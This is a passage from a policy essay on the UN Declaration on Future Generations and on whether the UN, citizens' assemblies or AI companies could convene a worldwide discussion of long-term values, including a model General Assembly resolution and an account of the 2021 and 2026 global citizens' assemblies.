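| Meeting (an option in the drafts) | Forum or meeting to review the Declaration itself | Review of implementation every five years | One review of implementation, in the Assembly's 83rd session |
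| Standing item on the Assembly's agenda | Offered as an option | Offered as an option | None |

Governments removed the rights of future generations from the draft Declaration in stages. "Rights" to thrive became "ability" in rev1 and "opportunity" in rev2, and rev3 dropped the last right that belonged to future people, the right to health. Many lawyers would regret this. *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets out a legal basis for such rights, and the UN bodies that wrote the questions and answers had called future generations "rights-holders" only months earlier. But the deletion probably helps the view that the Declaration permits a discussion of values. Human rights come with agreed lists and with committees that interpret them. The remaining phrase, "needs and interests", which UNESCO had used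 in its own 1997 declaration, has no such list.

The change to the dialogue clause is harder to interpret. Rev2 introduced interreligious dialogue with the aim of mutual understanding. The United Nations revision of 9 September kept that aim, but put it at the end of a long passage on returning cultural property to its countries of origin. The adopted text keeps the reference to cultural property and drops the aim. In principle this widens the clause, since participants in a dialogue without a stated purpose can discuss what they like, but the negotiators were probably thinking about museum collections.

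The deletion that counts most against the wide view concerns the proposed review meeting. One option in the zero draft was an annual forum or high-level meeting that would review the Declaration every five years or so "to reaffirm and update the responsibility of present generations", creating "a living compact between past, present, and future". To update that responsibility, the forum would have to discuss what the responsibility is. The co-facilitators kept this option in rev1, but no later draft came as close to a standing discussion of what the living owe to their descendants. In *Feedback on the Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, Winzer (2024) asked the co-facilitators in June, on behalf of the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, to commit the UN to all four institutional options. Governments instead narrowed the meeting's role, so that from rev2 onwards it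 would review implementation but not update the responsibility, and from rev3 there would be only one meeting.

Some delegations also seem to have found the subject unfamiliar. In a letter to delegations, Brandt and Wallace (2024) said they were attaching, by request, an explanation of "future-proofing" and "futures literacy". The text that accompanied the letter no longer used "future-proof".

In August the co-facilitators put rev3 through a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reports that several delegations objected to a total of 20 paragraphs. Surasky's *Broken Silence* (2024) names the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several developing countries among them. Two weeks before the summit, delegations still had not agreed on several paragraphs.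 Governments that argued this hard over the wording probably did not intend to agree to an open discussion of ultimate values, though a text can permit more than its negotiators intended.

### From interests to values

The main argument for the wide view starts from the Declaration's central promise and has five steps. It does not depend on the clauses about dialogue.

1. Governments have promised to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations.
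2. Nobody can safeguard a person's interests without some idea of what is good for that person.
3. Living people can say what they think is good for them. People who don't yet exist cannot, so somebody else has to judge.
4. A judgement about what is good for people is a judgement of value.
5. Governments therefore cannot carry out the Declaration without making judgements of value, and discussing those judgements is part of carrying it out.

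Guterres accepts the third step in his policy brief. He writes that future people are "not yet alive to tell us what they need or think", and that there is much about them that "we cannot presume to know". The fourth step is the weak point. On any sensible view of a good life, people will need food, clean water and protection from war. A large part of the Declaration is about interests of this kind, and a government could work on them for decades without discussing what life is for.

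But not every case is easy. If coral reefs die, people born in 2150 who have never seen one may not miss them. Philosophers usually distinguish three accounts of what makes a life go well. On the first two, which are based on pleasure and the satisfaction of desires, these people may have lost rather little. On the third, some things, such as knowledge or contact with nature, are good for people whether or not they want them, so the loss is serious. Policymakers who decide how much to spend on reefs rely on one of these accounts, even if they have never heard of any of them.

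The present generation also influences what later ones will want. In the twelfth commitment, governments promise to invest in education that passes on knowledge and skills from one generation to the next. Whoever designs a curriculum chooses what children learn to care about, so if those children grow up to be content, that does not prove the choice was right.

The reply is that governments have already answered these questions. They open the Declaration by reaffirming the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 2030 Agenda, and its commitments follow from principles that begin with the Charter and human rights. In the preamble, they call investment in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law "the most effective way" to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations. In the United Nations' *Issues Paper on the Intergovernmental Process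 for the Declaration on Future Generations*, published in June 2023, the co-facilitators already wanted the text to be based on the Charter and the Universal Declaration.

UN officials supply the reasoning. The 19 UN bodies argue that the principles in the Charter and in human rights law also support future generations, because those principles have no time limit. Guterres writes that the duty to preserve future people's enjoyment of human rights provides "clear benchmarks" for decisions on their behalf, and that there is no trade-off between present and future needs. The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations Summary of dialogues* (2023), a record of expert meetings held before the drafting, goes further and includes the suggestion that the needs and aspirations of present and future people are "one and the same". If all this is right, a convener who asked what is good for future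 people would be reopening a question that 193 governments consider settled.

This reply is partly right. A meeting under the Declaration could not treat racial equality or the equality of women as open questions, because governments put both among the Declaration's guiding principles. It would also have to start from the Charter, so it would have less freedom than the long reflection needs. In MacAskill's version, participants could ask whether the Charter itself contains a moral mistake that people today cannot see.

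However, the reply does not answer every question of value. When governments call peace and human rights the most effective way to safeguard interests, they are making a claim about means, which leaves open what the interests are. Human rights mostly protect people while they pursue different ends. Freedom of religion, for example, protects the monk and the atheist equally and does not determine which of them lives better. A list of rights also would not settle how much of the natural world to preserve or how far parents may alter the genes of their descendants.

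The claim that no trade-offs exist is also doubtful. Jacob Ellis, a panellist at the expert meetings, said that the needs and interests of future generations will differ from those of people today. In October 2024, the British mission to the UN and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, held two roundtables on the Declaration for diplomats, UN staff and civil-society groups. According to the Stimson Center's *Generating Impact with the Declaration on Future Generations and Futures Thinking*, participants found that when budgets seem to force a choice between today and tomorrow, "today always takes priority". Dividing a budget between present and future generations requires some view about what each is owed.

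The Declaration even records an unresolved disagreement about values. Governments began with a draft in which they would "guarantee climate justice", but the final text notes only the importance "for some" of the concept, which it puts in quotation marks. They did not agree in 2024 on what justice requires between rich and poor countries or between generations.

One passage in the UN bodies' questions and answers suggests a better-defined subject for discussion. The UN bodies say that the principles and values that will guide people in the future "will have to be a choice made by the future generations". This need not rule out discussing values now. If later generations are to choose, people alive now must avoid choosing for them, and it isn't obvious which present decisions would take the choice away. Changes to the human genome might, and so might the extinction of a language or a powerful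 AI system with fixed goals. Deciding which of these to postpone, and what to give up in the meantime, requires a discussion of values. That discussion would fall within a promise to safeguard the interests of future generations, and it would not require predicting what those generations will believe.

### Who can speak for people not yet born

The people such a discussion most concerns cannot attend it. In the eighth principle, governments call for the participation of persons with disabilities "of present and future generations", including in decision-making, though future people cannot take part. Intergenerational dialogue doesn't solve this problem, because it takes place between people who are already alive, and the young among them have interests of their own. Nudhara Yusuf told the expert meetings in 2023 that institutions should not conflate young people with future generations, partly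 because this leaves the young with a burden that belongs to everyone. Guterres makes the same point in his brief.

The usual remedy is to appoint a proxy to speak for future people. Guterres wanted the envoy to be "a voice for future generations", and Wales has had a commissioner with a similar task since the 2010s. Political theorists disagree about whether a proxy can represent the unborn at all. Voters can choose their representatives and dismiss those who serve them badly, but future people can do neither. If one proxy says that people in 2300 would want every living language kept and another says they would prefer a common language, nobody can find out which of them is right. Each may be presenting their own values with more authority than those values deserve.

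Defenders of proxies can answer that a guardian speaks for an infant who never chose one, and that a fallible spokesman may be better than none, since the interests of future people otherwise usually go unmentioned. But a guardian knows the child and can be held to account once the child grows up, whereas the envoy would die long before most future people were born. A proxy can therefore warn with confidence about famine or a ruined climate, where there is little doubt about what future people would say. On the contested questions that a deliberation about long-term values would cover, a proxy knows no more than anyone else.

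Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, offered a way round the difficulty in *Representing Future Generations* (2010). He argues that democracies are biased towards the present and proposes "democratic trusteeship". The trustees' main task is to protect the democratic process, so that future citizens have at least as much capacity for collective decisions as people have now. Working out what those citizens will want is secondary. This is close to what the UN bodies say about leaving values to future generations. It also gives an envoy or a convener a job that does not depend on guesswork, because they can ask whether a present decision narrows later choices without knowing what people will choose.

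Thompson's approach assumes that future people should govern themselves democratically, a value that not every UN member practises. A UN convener would probably have to talk about keeping choices open and less about elections.

A discussion among living people may not need a proxy for future generations. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2016), a collection edited by Iñigo González-Ricoy and Axel Gosseries, considers both an ombudsman for future generations and a legislative chamber of randomly selected citizens. The ombudsman would claim to speak for people who do not exist, while the citizens would speak for themselves and, with no election to win, would be freer to think about the distant future. A UN convener who followed the citizens' model could ask participants what they believe they owe to later generations, which they are entitled to answer, and could bring in a proxy as a witness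 with no vote.

### What advocates claim for the Declaration

SOIF, a foresight non-profit that has campaigned for the envoy, has probably done more than any other organisation to promote the Declaration. In *One Year in Practice*, SOIF's review of the first year, Arakkal, West and colleagues (2025) call the text a "north star" and a living framework that people can adapt to new trends. They think that one paragraph, in which governments promise a whole-of-government approach to safeguarding future generations, could reshape policymaking and institutions. They also describe the Declaration as the only part of the Pact that governments adopted by consensus. This seems to overstate the difference, since governments adopted the entire Pact without a vote and were still arguing over the Declaration that September. An advocate in CIVICUS Lens' *Civil society will help bring the UN Declaration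 on Future Generations* compares the Declaration with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which also began as words on paper.

SOIF and the missions of Jamaica, Kenya and the Netherlands have tested the claim of adaptability in a series of dialogues, applying the Declaration to UN reform, the African Union's long-term plan, development finance and debt, social development and the Sustainable Development Goals. All of these were already on the UN's agenda, and the recommendations were mostly about foresight, budgets and training. Participants at the Stimson Center's roundtables had similarly asked for a "significant interpretation exercise" on how the Declaration could help with existing problems, such as unsustainable debt, transitional justice and food security. So the Declaration's supporters do interpret it freely, but to advance goals that governments already hold.

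The main exception came from the dialogue on the development goals, which recommended starting work on "Future Development Goals" for the period after 2030, with 2050 and 2100 as horizons. People who set goals for 2100 have to discuss what they want the world to be like by then, so this work could become the most practical route from the Declaration to a discussion of ends.

One of SOIF's examples from outside the UN shows what such a discussion might involve. In 2024 the king of Mbessa, in Cameroon, set up a Commission for Future Generations and Sustainability. Its mandate includes the wellbeing of present and future generations, "human and nonhuman alike", whereas governments at the summit wrote almost entirely about people. Cultures differ on whether animals and forests matter for their own sake, and an intercultural dialogue could take up that question.

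The other example is a citizens' assembly in Norway on how to use the country's great national wealth. Seven civil-society organisations convened 56 people from across the country between January and May 2025. They met in eight sessions under the OECD's guidelines, heard from experts and agreed on 19 recommendations for using the money responsibly for present and future generations. This was deliberation in the full sense, and it covered ethics as well as investment policy. But SOIF lists the assembly as an example of the Declaration's principles and does not claim that the Declaration caused it. The organisers did not need a UN mandate, and the only promise of follow-up that Arakkal and her colleagues mention is from civil-society groups, which said they would promote the recommendations.

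Nobody has organised anything similar internationally on the basis of the Declaration. SOIF's 2025 review finds "a notable absence of convening platforms" even for the advocates, experts and practitioners who already support it. When SOIF asked 32 experts from its own network where the Declaration could achieve most, 69% chose climate action and environmental justice, and 31% chose intergenerational dialogue and participation.

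## The view that a new mandate is needed, and the reviews due in 2027 and 2028

SOIF's complaint about missing platforms fits what governments have adopted so far. The Dialogue and the Declaration both allow for a discussion of values, but no UN body has the job of convening one. One response is that the Assembly should create that mandate. Supporters could propose it at the reviews of the Compact and the Declaration, which governments have promised to hold between 2027 and 2029.

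Hale, Chalali and Salinas Leyva (2024), in *A Voice and Forum for Future Generations in the United Nations*, made part of this argument five months before the summit. They credited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with prompting new systems to protect rights around the world. But they did not expect a declaration on future generations to implement itself, and wanted an envoy and a permanent forum alongside it. In the forum, governments would learn from each other, review progress and develop joint approaches. They did not suggest using it to debate what kind of future to aim for. The case for that further step rests on comparing the adopted wording with the five requirements for a convener.

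### The calendar

General Assembly sessions run from September to September. The 81st began in September 2026, and the relevant events could continue until the 83rd ends in September 2029.

| When | Event | What governments have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 (81st session) | The Assembly's President appoints two co-facilitators for the review of the Compact | The co-facilitators consult governments on the format |
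| May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York | Its co-chairs hold talks on "common understandings" to feed into the review |
| September 2027 to September 2028 (82nd session) | High-level review of the Compact | The Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue |
| Start of the 83rd session, September 2028 | Heads of state and government review the whole Pact | They consider its overall implementation |
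| At any point in the 83rd session | Plenary meeting on future generations | Governments review the Declaration, with a report by the Secretary-General |

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the month of the second Dialogue. UN staff have begun collecting data for the Secretary-General's report on the Compact, according to *Follow-up and review action 13*, a page of the UN's progress tracker. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so a successor who made none of the original proposals will present that report and the one on the Declaration.

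The talks about format will settle who may speak at the review of the Compact and whether governments negotiate a text there, so they deserve more attention than they are likely to get. In paragraph 74 of the Compact, governments promise the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". They also say the review will assess progress against the Compact's objectives and identify emerging opportunities and challenges. Supporters of a new mandate could use the second purpose to argue that AI now raises choices that later generations ought to make.

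Supporters of a new mandate cannot rely on a deadline to force a decision. Under paragraph 12 of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference during the review. It set no expiry date, so if governments decide nothing, the Panel and the Dialogue will probably carry on under their present terms. The first Panel members' three-year terms also run past the end of the 82nd session.

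In the Declaration, governments agreed to hold the plenary meeting on future generations "during" the 83rd session, which allows any date up to September 2029. Tilbury places the meeting at the start of the session, in 2028, and reports that the European Commission timed a progress report on its own strategy for intergenerational fairness to match. The confusion probably comes from the Pact's preamble, where governments promise a separate review of the whole Pact "at the beginning of" the same session.

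Governments could combine the two meetings. A combined meeting would bring heads of state, which helps when a proposal needs political backing, but they would have to divide their attention between the Declaration and the Pact's 56 actions. A separate meeting in 2029 would probably attract fewer leaders but give governments several more months to negotiate a text.

### Bodies that would need new authority

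People proposed new purposes for the Trusteeship Council long before the summit. In 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan wanted it to become a forum where states would exercise joint responsibility for the environment, the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The news agency IPS reported his view that, since governments had refused to abolish the Council, the Assembly could at least give it something to do. States disagreed about the Council's future in an Assembly debate that October (United Nations, 1997). Malta backed Annan's plan. Lesotho saw no urgent need to abolish a body that held no meetings, had no staff and used no UN resources, while Brazil pointed out that the Council had finished its work.

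Annan returned to the subject in the United Nations' *A new concept of trusteeship* (1998), a short note to the Assembly. He argued that "no high-level deliberative forum" existed that could take a long-term view of global trends in these areas and advise the world on them. He left the detailed plan to a task force on the environment and expected the Assembly to review the proposal "at a later date". According to a United Nations (1998) press release, the Assembly had the note before it that April, together with several other papers on reform. The Council remained dormant.

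Guterres revived the idea in the United Nations report of 2021, extended it from the global commons to succeeding generations and suggested that groups other than governments should take part. The Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith organisation, supports him in *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* and goes further. It wants states to amend the UN Charter so that the Council acts as trustee for future generations. Participants in an online consultation summarised by the Stimson Center (2022) questioned whether the Council would have the capacity and whether anyone could carry out its recommendations. Guterres conceded in the United Nations policy brief of 2023 that the proposal "did not find favour among Member States".

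The Charter would make the change difficult even if they agreed to it. Articles 87 and 88 give the Trusteeship Council functions only in relation to trust territories, none of which remain. Under Article 86, its only members are now the five permanent members of the Security Council, an odd choice of trustees for future generations. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the UN's members and then ratification by two-thirds, including all five permanent members, so any one of the five could block it. By contrast, Article 22 allows the General Assembly to create subsidiary bodies by resolution.

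Guterres chose this easier route in 2023, when he recommended a commission on future generations that would report to the Assembly. The first function he listed for it was deliberating, but like Hale and colleagues' forum, it would discuss means, in this case how to put the Declaration's principles into practice.

Hale and colleagues list further options, including a free-standing council, an informal group of interested states and a standing item on the Assembly's agenda. They also suggest widening the mandate of the High-level Political Forum, the UN's annual meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals, after 2030. This may be their most promising option for a discussion of ends, because the Forum could take up the proposed "Future Development Goals". Participants at a Stimson Center meeting in March 2022 proposed a UN Parliamentary Assembly and a World Citizens' Initiative, under which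 a large enough petition could put an item on the UN's agenda (Stimson Center 2022). Either could raise the subject without waiting for a government.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill pay more attention to how people would deliberate, though they write about national governments. They propose "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve full-time for about two years on a salary similar to a legislator's. Members could summon experts and, ideally, set their own agenda. Their advice would not bind the government, but John and MacAskill expect that ignoring it would damage the government's reputation. They cite Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, whose deliberations led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion.

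John and MacAskill are more tentative about a legislative chamber devoted to future generations, whose members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later. The UN has no legislature to add such a chamber to. They also note that Hungary's and Israel's commissioners for future generations, who had stronger powers, lasted only about four and five years. They conclude that modest advisory bodies should come first, partly because later governments are less likely to repeal them. The same reasoning favours a few paragraphs in an Assembly resolution over an amendment to the Charter.

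A futures assembly would still need to change its members' role before it could discuss long-term values. John and MacAskill want members to act as proxies for future generations, but in that discussion they would speak for themselves.

### A model mandate

No government has proposed the following paragraphs. They illustrate how little text the Assembly would need to adopt in order to meet all five requirements:

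> 1. *Decides* to convene a world citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen by lot and serving in their personal capacity, to deliberate on what present generations owe to future generations, including which aims should guide irreversible decisions and which of those decisions to postpone;
>
> 2. *Also decides* that the citizens' assembly will meet for at least ten days a year for two years, and again every five years, that an independent secretariat will determine its procedure, and that its report will record disagreements as fully as agreements;
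>
> 3. *Requests* the Secretary-General to submit the report to the General Assembly, and *decides* to debate it in plenary within six months and to adopt a reply giving reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation.

In the model resolution, the words "which aims should guide decisions" would make ends part of the task. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly established the Dialogue "with a view to" helping AI contribute to the development goals. In the sixth action of the Declaration, governments offer to work with outsiders on "long-term and forward-thinking ideas" for safeguarding interests they do not define. The model question is still much narrower than MacAskill's question about the good society, but 200 strangers could make some progress on it in twenty days. As a separate resolution, the model would also avoid the restriction to non-military AI, which governments would probably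 keep if they only rewrote the Dialogue's terms.

The Dialogue involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but the citizens' assembly would reserve no seats for either. The phrase "in their personal capacity" comes from the paragraph on the Panel, whose members are independent but chosen for their expertise. Assembly members would be chosen by lot and would need no expertise, and Panel members could appear as expert witnesses. If seats were drawn in proportion to population, India would receive about 35 of the 200 and Tuvalu would usually receive none. Small states would object, and a compromise might guarantee some seats to each region.

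The Dialogue can meet for at most two days a year. The model requires at least twenty days over two years, five times the Dialogue's maximum for the same period. The citizens' assembly would also meet again every five years, so it could revise its earlier conclusions, as the forum in the zero draft of the Declaration could have done.

**Freedom to leave questions open.** The Assembly has told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". Under the model, governments would set the question but not control the procedure. Participants would not have to agree, and the organiser would have to publish their disagreements.

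In the Declaration, governments ask for a report on implementation "for consideration" at the plenary meeting. They can satisfy that wording by taking note of the report, whereas the model requires them to give reasons. John and MacAskill similarly suggest that government research institutes could have the power to make the legislature read and respond to their advice.

The duty to reply is the weakest part of the model. One session of the General Assembly cannot bind the next, and a reply that 193 governments negotiate could be so vague that it does not address the recommendations. A more modest version would invite each government to reply separately and have the Secretary-General publish the replies. This would produce no common position, but it would show which governments had engaged with the recommendations.

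Otherwise the three paragraphs concern only the UN's own affairs, which the Assembly can decide, though it would have to find the funding. It could legally adopt them in any session. A review is a convenient time to do so mainly because governments will already be reading reports, sending ministers and negotiating on the subject.

### What past reviews have changed

Sceptics can reply that when the UN reviews a mandate, governments usually renew it as it is. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies and civil society, is probably the closest parallel to the Dialogue, since it too can discuss but not decide. Governments agreed to create it in 2005 at a summit on the information society. The Assembly extended it by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015, then made it permanent in December 2025. Its basic tasks hardly changed over those twenty years. According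 to a United Nations (2025) draft for the December meeting, the 2015 review had requested another review in 2025.

Proposals on future generations have done no better. In 2013 Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, offered governments three options: a high commissioner or envoy, a standing item at the High-level Political Forum, and coordination between UN agencies. Guterres acknowledges in his policy brief that only coordination made progress. Annan's plan for the Trusteeship Council never reached a decision. In 1997 Annan also asked for items on the Assembly's agenda to lapse after a set time unless governments voted to renew them, which suggests that governments seldom dropped items on their own initiative.

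But some reviews have produced new institutions. At the 2005 World Summit, held largely to review progress since the Millennium Declaration, governments agreed to create the Human Rights Council and the Peacebuilding Commission. In 2012, at a conference held twenty years after the Rio Earth Summit, they agreed to set up the High-level Political Forum. The Human Rights Council and the Forum each replaced a commission that many governments thought had failed, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan had proposed the Council several months before the 2005 summit. No Secretary-General has proposed a citizens' assembly on long-term values, and such an assembly would not replace a failed body.

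The objection is therefore strongest for the review of the Compact. The Panel and the Dialogue will be about two years old, few governments will want to reopen terms that took eight months to negotiate, and the easiest course will be to let both continue. The Assembly's resolution of March 2026 on how it creates and reviews mandates may make governments even more cautious about adding any.

The plenary meeting on future generations differs because the Declaration created no permanent body for governments to renew. Governments could create one at the meeting, but the Declaration commits them only to reporting on what they have done, not to negotiating an outcome. Supporters of a new mandate would therefore have to secure a separate resolution or get the question of an outcome into the talks about the meeting's format. They would also need governments to sponsor the mandate. Tilbury reports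 that Jamaica and the Netherlands, which co-facilitated the Declaration, now convene a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press for the Declaration's implementation, and these states would be the obvious ones to ask.

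## The view that someone other than the United Nations should convene

Even under the model mandate, governments would set the question, find the money and decide how to reply. Some people who want a worldwide discussion think this gives governments too much control. The organisers of global citizens' assemblies have published part of the argument, and critics of the long reflection go further and object to any convener. Neither group seems to have written about a UN discussion of long-term values, so the case against the UN has to be pieced together from their separate arguments.

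### Whom governments speak for

A delegate in the General Assembly speaks for a government, and some governments, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, have never had to win a competitive national election. This matters less for most UN business, where the government that signs an agreement also has to carry it out, than for questions about what makes a life good. A ministry knows no more about those questions than its citizens do, and a government that imprisons its critics has a motive to misreport what its citizens think. Elected governments have a milder version of the problem, because they were elected on issues such as taxes and hospitals, and voters have not told them what they want for the next thousand years.

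Guterres accepts part of this. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Saturday Opening Ceremony* (2024), he told an audience in New York the day before the summit that "people want a say in the decisions that affect them", but added that governments have the primary responsibility. At the same event, Saumya Aggarwal of Youth for Peace International passed on young participants' recommendations, which included a global citizens' assembly.

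Defenders of the UN can argue that nearly everyone alive has a government there, however imperfect, while a foundation that appoints itself convener answers mainly to its trustees and donors. Governments also control armies, borders and the laws under which companies operate, so no agreement to postpone an irreversible step would hold without them. This is a good reason to bring the results of a discussion to the UN, but a weaker one for having delegates hold the discussion. A UN citizens' assembly chosen by lot would avoid most of the objection to delegates, though governments would still write its question.

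### Agreement on words

When any determined delegation can hold up a text, drafters look for words that each side can read in its own way. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying both appeal to human dignity, so all 193 governments could endorse a sentence about dignity without taking a position on assisted dying or anything else that divides them. In climate finance, such ambiguity can let cooperation start while the argument continues. It does more harm in a discussion of values, because participants need to see where they disagree.

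The UN's defenders have a good reply in human rights law. The Universal Declaration names specific rights, and the General Assembly adopted it in 1948 with 48 states in favour and none against. Eight abstained, among them the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, so the record shows who had doubts. States that ratify the later treaties can also enter reservations stating publicly which parts they don't accept. No other global institution has produced as definite a statement of values, or as clear a list of dissenters.

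This reply shows that the UN can still record disagreement through votes, reservations and formal explanations of position. Diplomats prefer consensus because it gives a text more political weight. The objection is therefore to the habit of seeking consensus, which the Assembly could suspend for a report on long-term values. Citizens' assemblies outside the UN have a similar habit.

### Closing questions too early

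An official text tends to last. UN resolutions routinely begin by reaffirming earlier ones, as the Declaration on Future Generations does with documents from the 1940s. If governments adopted a statement of humanity's long-term values in 2029, their successors would probably still be reaffirming it in 2060, even after the reasons for its wording had been forgotten. A resolution doesn't bind states, but people can build it into things that are harder to change. Anthropic, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when it wrote principles for its Claude models in 2023, and other developers could use a newer official text just as easily.

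In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Ord expresses a related fear that a world with a single point of control could lock in bad values permanently. He would keep binding international rules to the minimum that safety requires. The UN is far from having that kind of central control, but his warning still counts against any process that ends in one authoritative answer.

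The UN's defenders can point to the non-governmental groups that take part in its work. Article 71 of the Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to consult these groups, and thousands are accredited to attend meetings and submit statements. They can object to a text while it is being drafted and after governments adopt it. "We do not always agree, and that is fine," Carole Osero-Ageng'o, who co-chaired the UN's 2024 civil society conference, told an audience in New York.

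Civil society groups have limited independence, because a committee of 19 governments screens their applications for consultative status and can delay groups it dislikes. In his foreword to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the first global citizens' assembly, the political theorist John Dryzek calls the activities of global civil society valuable but "demographically unrepresentative", and notes that organisations based in the global North dominate them. Campaigners also usually want stronger commitments, and few lobby for leaving a question open. A fixed date for reopening the text would probably protect later generations better than more seats for campaigners.

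### The Global Assembly of 2021

Dryzek thinks a global citizens' assembly "has a lot going for it" compared with consultations and lobbying. Civil-society organisations initiated the first one, which met online in late 2021.

Its organisers began on 24 June by drawing 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA data on population density, as Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* explains. They recruited a community organisation near each point. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), these local hosts knocked on doors and approached people in the street to build a pool of candidates. The organisers then chose members so that the group resembled the world's population in age, gender, education and views on climate change. According to a press report written before the selection and reproduced in e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks*, 60 of the 100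 were expected to come from Asia and 70 to earn ten dollars a day or less.

According to Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, 98 people took part. They met in 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December, for 68 hours in total. They worked mostly in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker. Local hosts arranged translation and internet access, and members received a stipend.

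They discussed how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The question was deliberately broad because an advisory committee of nine experts thought that citizens could offer moral guidance and leave the detailed policy to specialists. This makes the assembly a better precedent for a discussion of values than most citizens' assemblies. The result, Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, aims at a flourishing earth for all humans and other species and "for all future generations". By including other species, the members, who were chosen by lot, went further than governments did three years later in the Declaration on Future Generations, which is almost entirely about people.

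The evaluation is frank about the assembly's faults, although its lead author had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees. Curato and colleagues interviewed 48 members, facilitators, hosts and organisers, surveyed members at several points and studied transcripts. They concluded that members learned a great deal but deliberated less. Many members described the assembly as a classroom, with facilitators as teachers and other members as classmates rather than people whose ideas they might test. Experts gave their evidence in recorded videos, so members had little opportunity to question it.

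The group was also less diverse in opinion than in background. Most members called for fairer and faster action on climate change, but hardly anyone challenged economic growth as a goal or doubted that the climate was changing. The evaluators suspect that the experts had set the limits of the discussion. An assembly on long-term values would have this problem more severely, because there is no neutral panel of experts on what is worth pursuing. Its organisers would have to decide whether to invite a utilitarian, an imam or a Wayúu elder, and each choice would affect the result.

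Members also spoke to one another through English, and translators sometimes reduced a long story to a single sentence. People often explain what they value by telling stories, so this loss would matter more in a discussion of ultimate goals than in one about emissions targets. Some members faced greater practical obstacles than others. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach her host and translator, then travelled back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

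No public authority had commissioned the assembly, so no one was obliged to respond to it. Members presented an interim draft on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow, and finished the text after the conference ended. The organisers had an endorsement from Guterres and speaking slots at several events, but Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy. One organiser told them the team had assumed from the start that institutions would ignore the recommendations.

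They attribute part of this failure to the question, because its broad moral remit produced general statements that negotiators could not easily use. Narrowing the question to one item on the negotiators' agenda might have helped. But it would also have made the exercise much less useful to anyone interested in long-term values, because the items on which governments are ready to act are mostly about means rather than ends.

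### Plans for a permanent assembly

The organisers want to make the assembly permanent. International IDEA (2025), which interviewed the organiser Claire Mellier, reports that a coalition of more than 40 organisations formed for this purpose during the Summit of the Future and wants the assembly to deal with global problems besides climate. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, reported that the plan was for a core assembly of 300 people and local assemblies that anyone could run, with the aim of reaching over ten million people by 2030. Brazil's government intended to place the assembly "at the heart" of COP30, the climate conference it hosted in November 2025.

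The assembly that followed was smaller and later. Organisers drew the locations in September 2025, slightly favouring regions that climate change threatens, and settled on 105 members in early January 2026. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, the members met in 14 three-hour online sessions between 17 January and 14 March. They began two months after COP30 closed and met for 26 fewer hours than the 2021 assembly.

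Global Assemblies' *22 Calls to Action* gives the members' question as what changes, "if any", people should make to the way they grow, share and eat food so that everyone has enough while tackling climate change. Members could recommend no changes, but the question set the goals. Members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support. One would tie at least three-quarters of farming subsidies to sustainable practice.

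Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) also reports that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the deliberations, including among people from livestock communities. This may be the most important result of either assembly, because people changing their minds after hearing reasons is what distinguishes deliberation from polling. But the account comes from Rich Wilson, a leader of the Iswe Foundation, which helped to organise the assembly, and he doesn't explain how the organisers measured support. His remark that "nobody engineered that" needs an outside check, given what the evaluators of the 2021 assembly found about the influence of experts.

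The organisers shared the results with policymakers, scientists and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, and they hope to feed them into the UN climate process. Iswe Foundation's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* announces a channel that may help. The assembly's supporters offer it as an alternative to diplomacy, but they depend on diplomats to respond to its calls, which Wilson accepts governments can ignore.

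It also has its own legitimacy problem. A community host in South Asia told the evaluators that citizens' assemblies were "global north terms" and might have little to do with what people elsewhere demand of politics. Lottery selection makes a group resemble the world's population, but it doesn't give the other eight billion people a reason to accept what the group decides. Unlike governments, the 105 members don't even claim to have the authority of the people they resemble.

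### Public input run by a company

A company that builds AI systems can consult the public without involving a government and then act on the answers. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 participants, and OpenAI reported another exercise in August 2025.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political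 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

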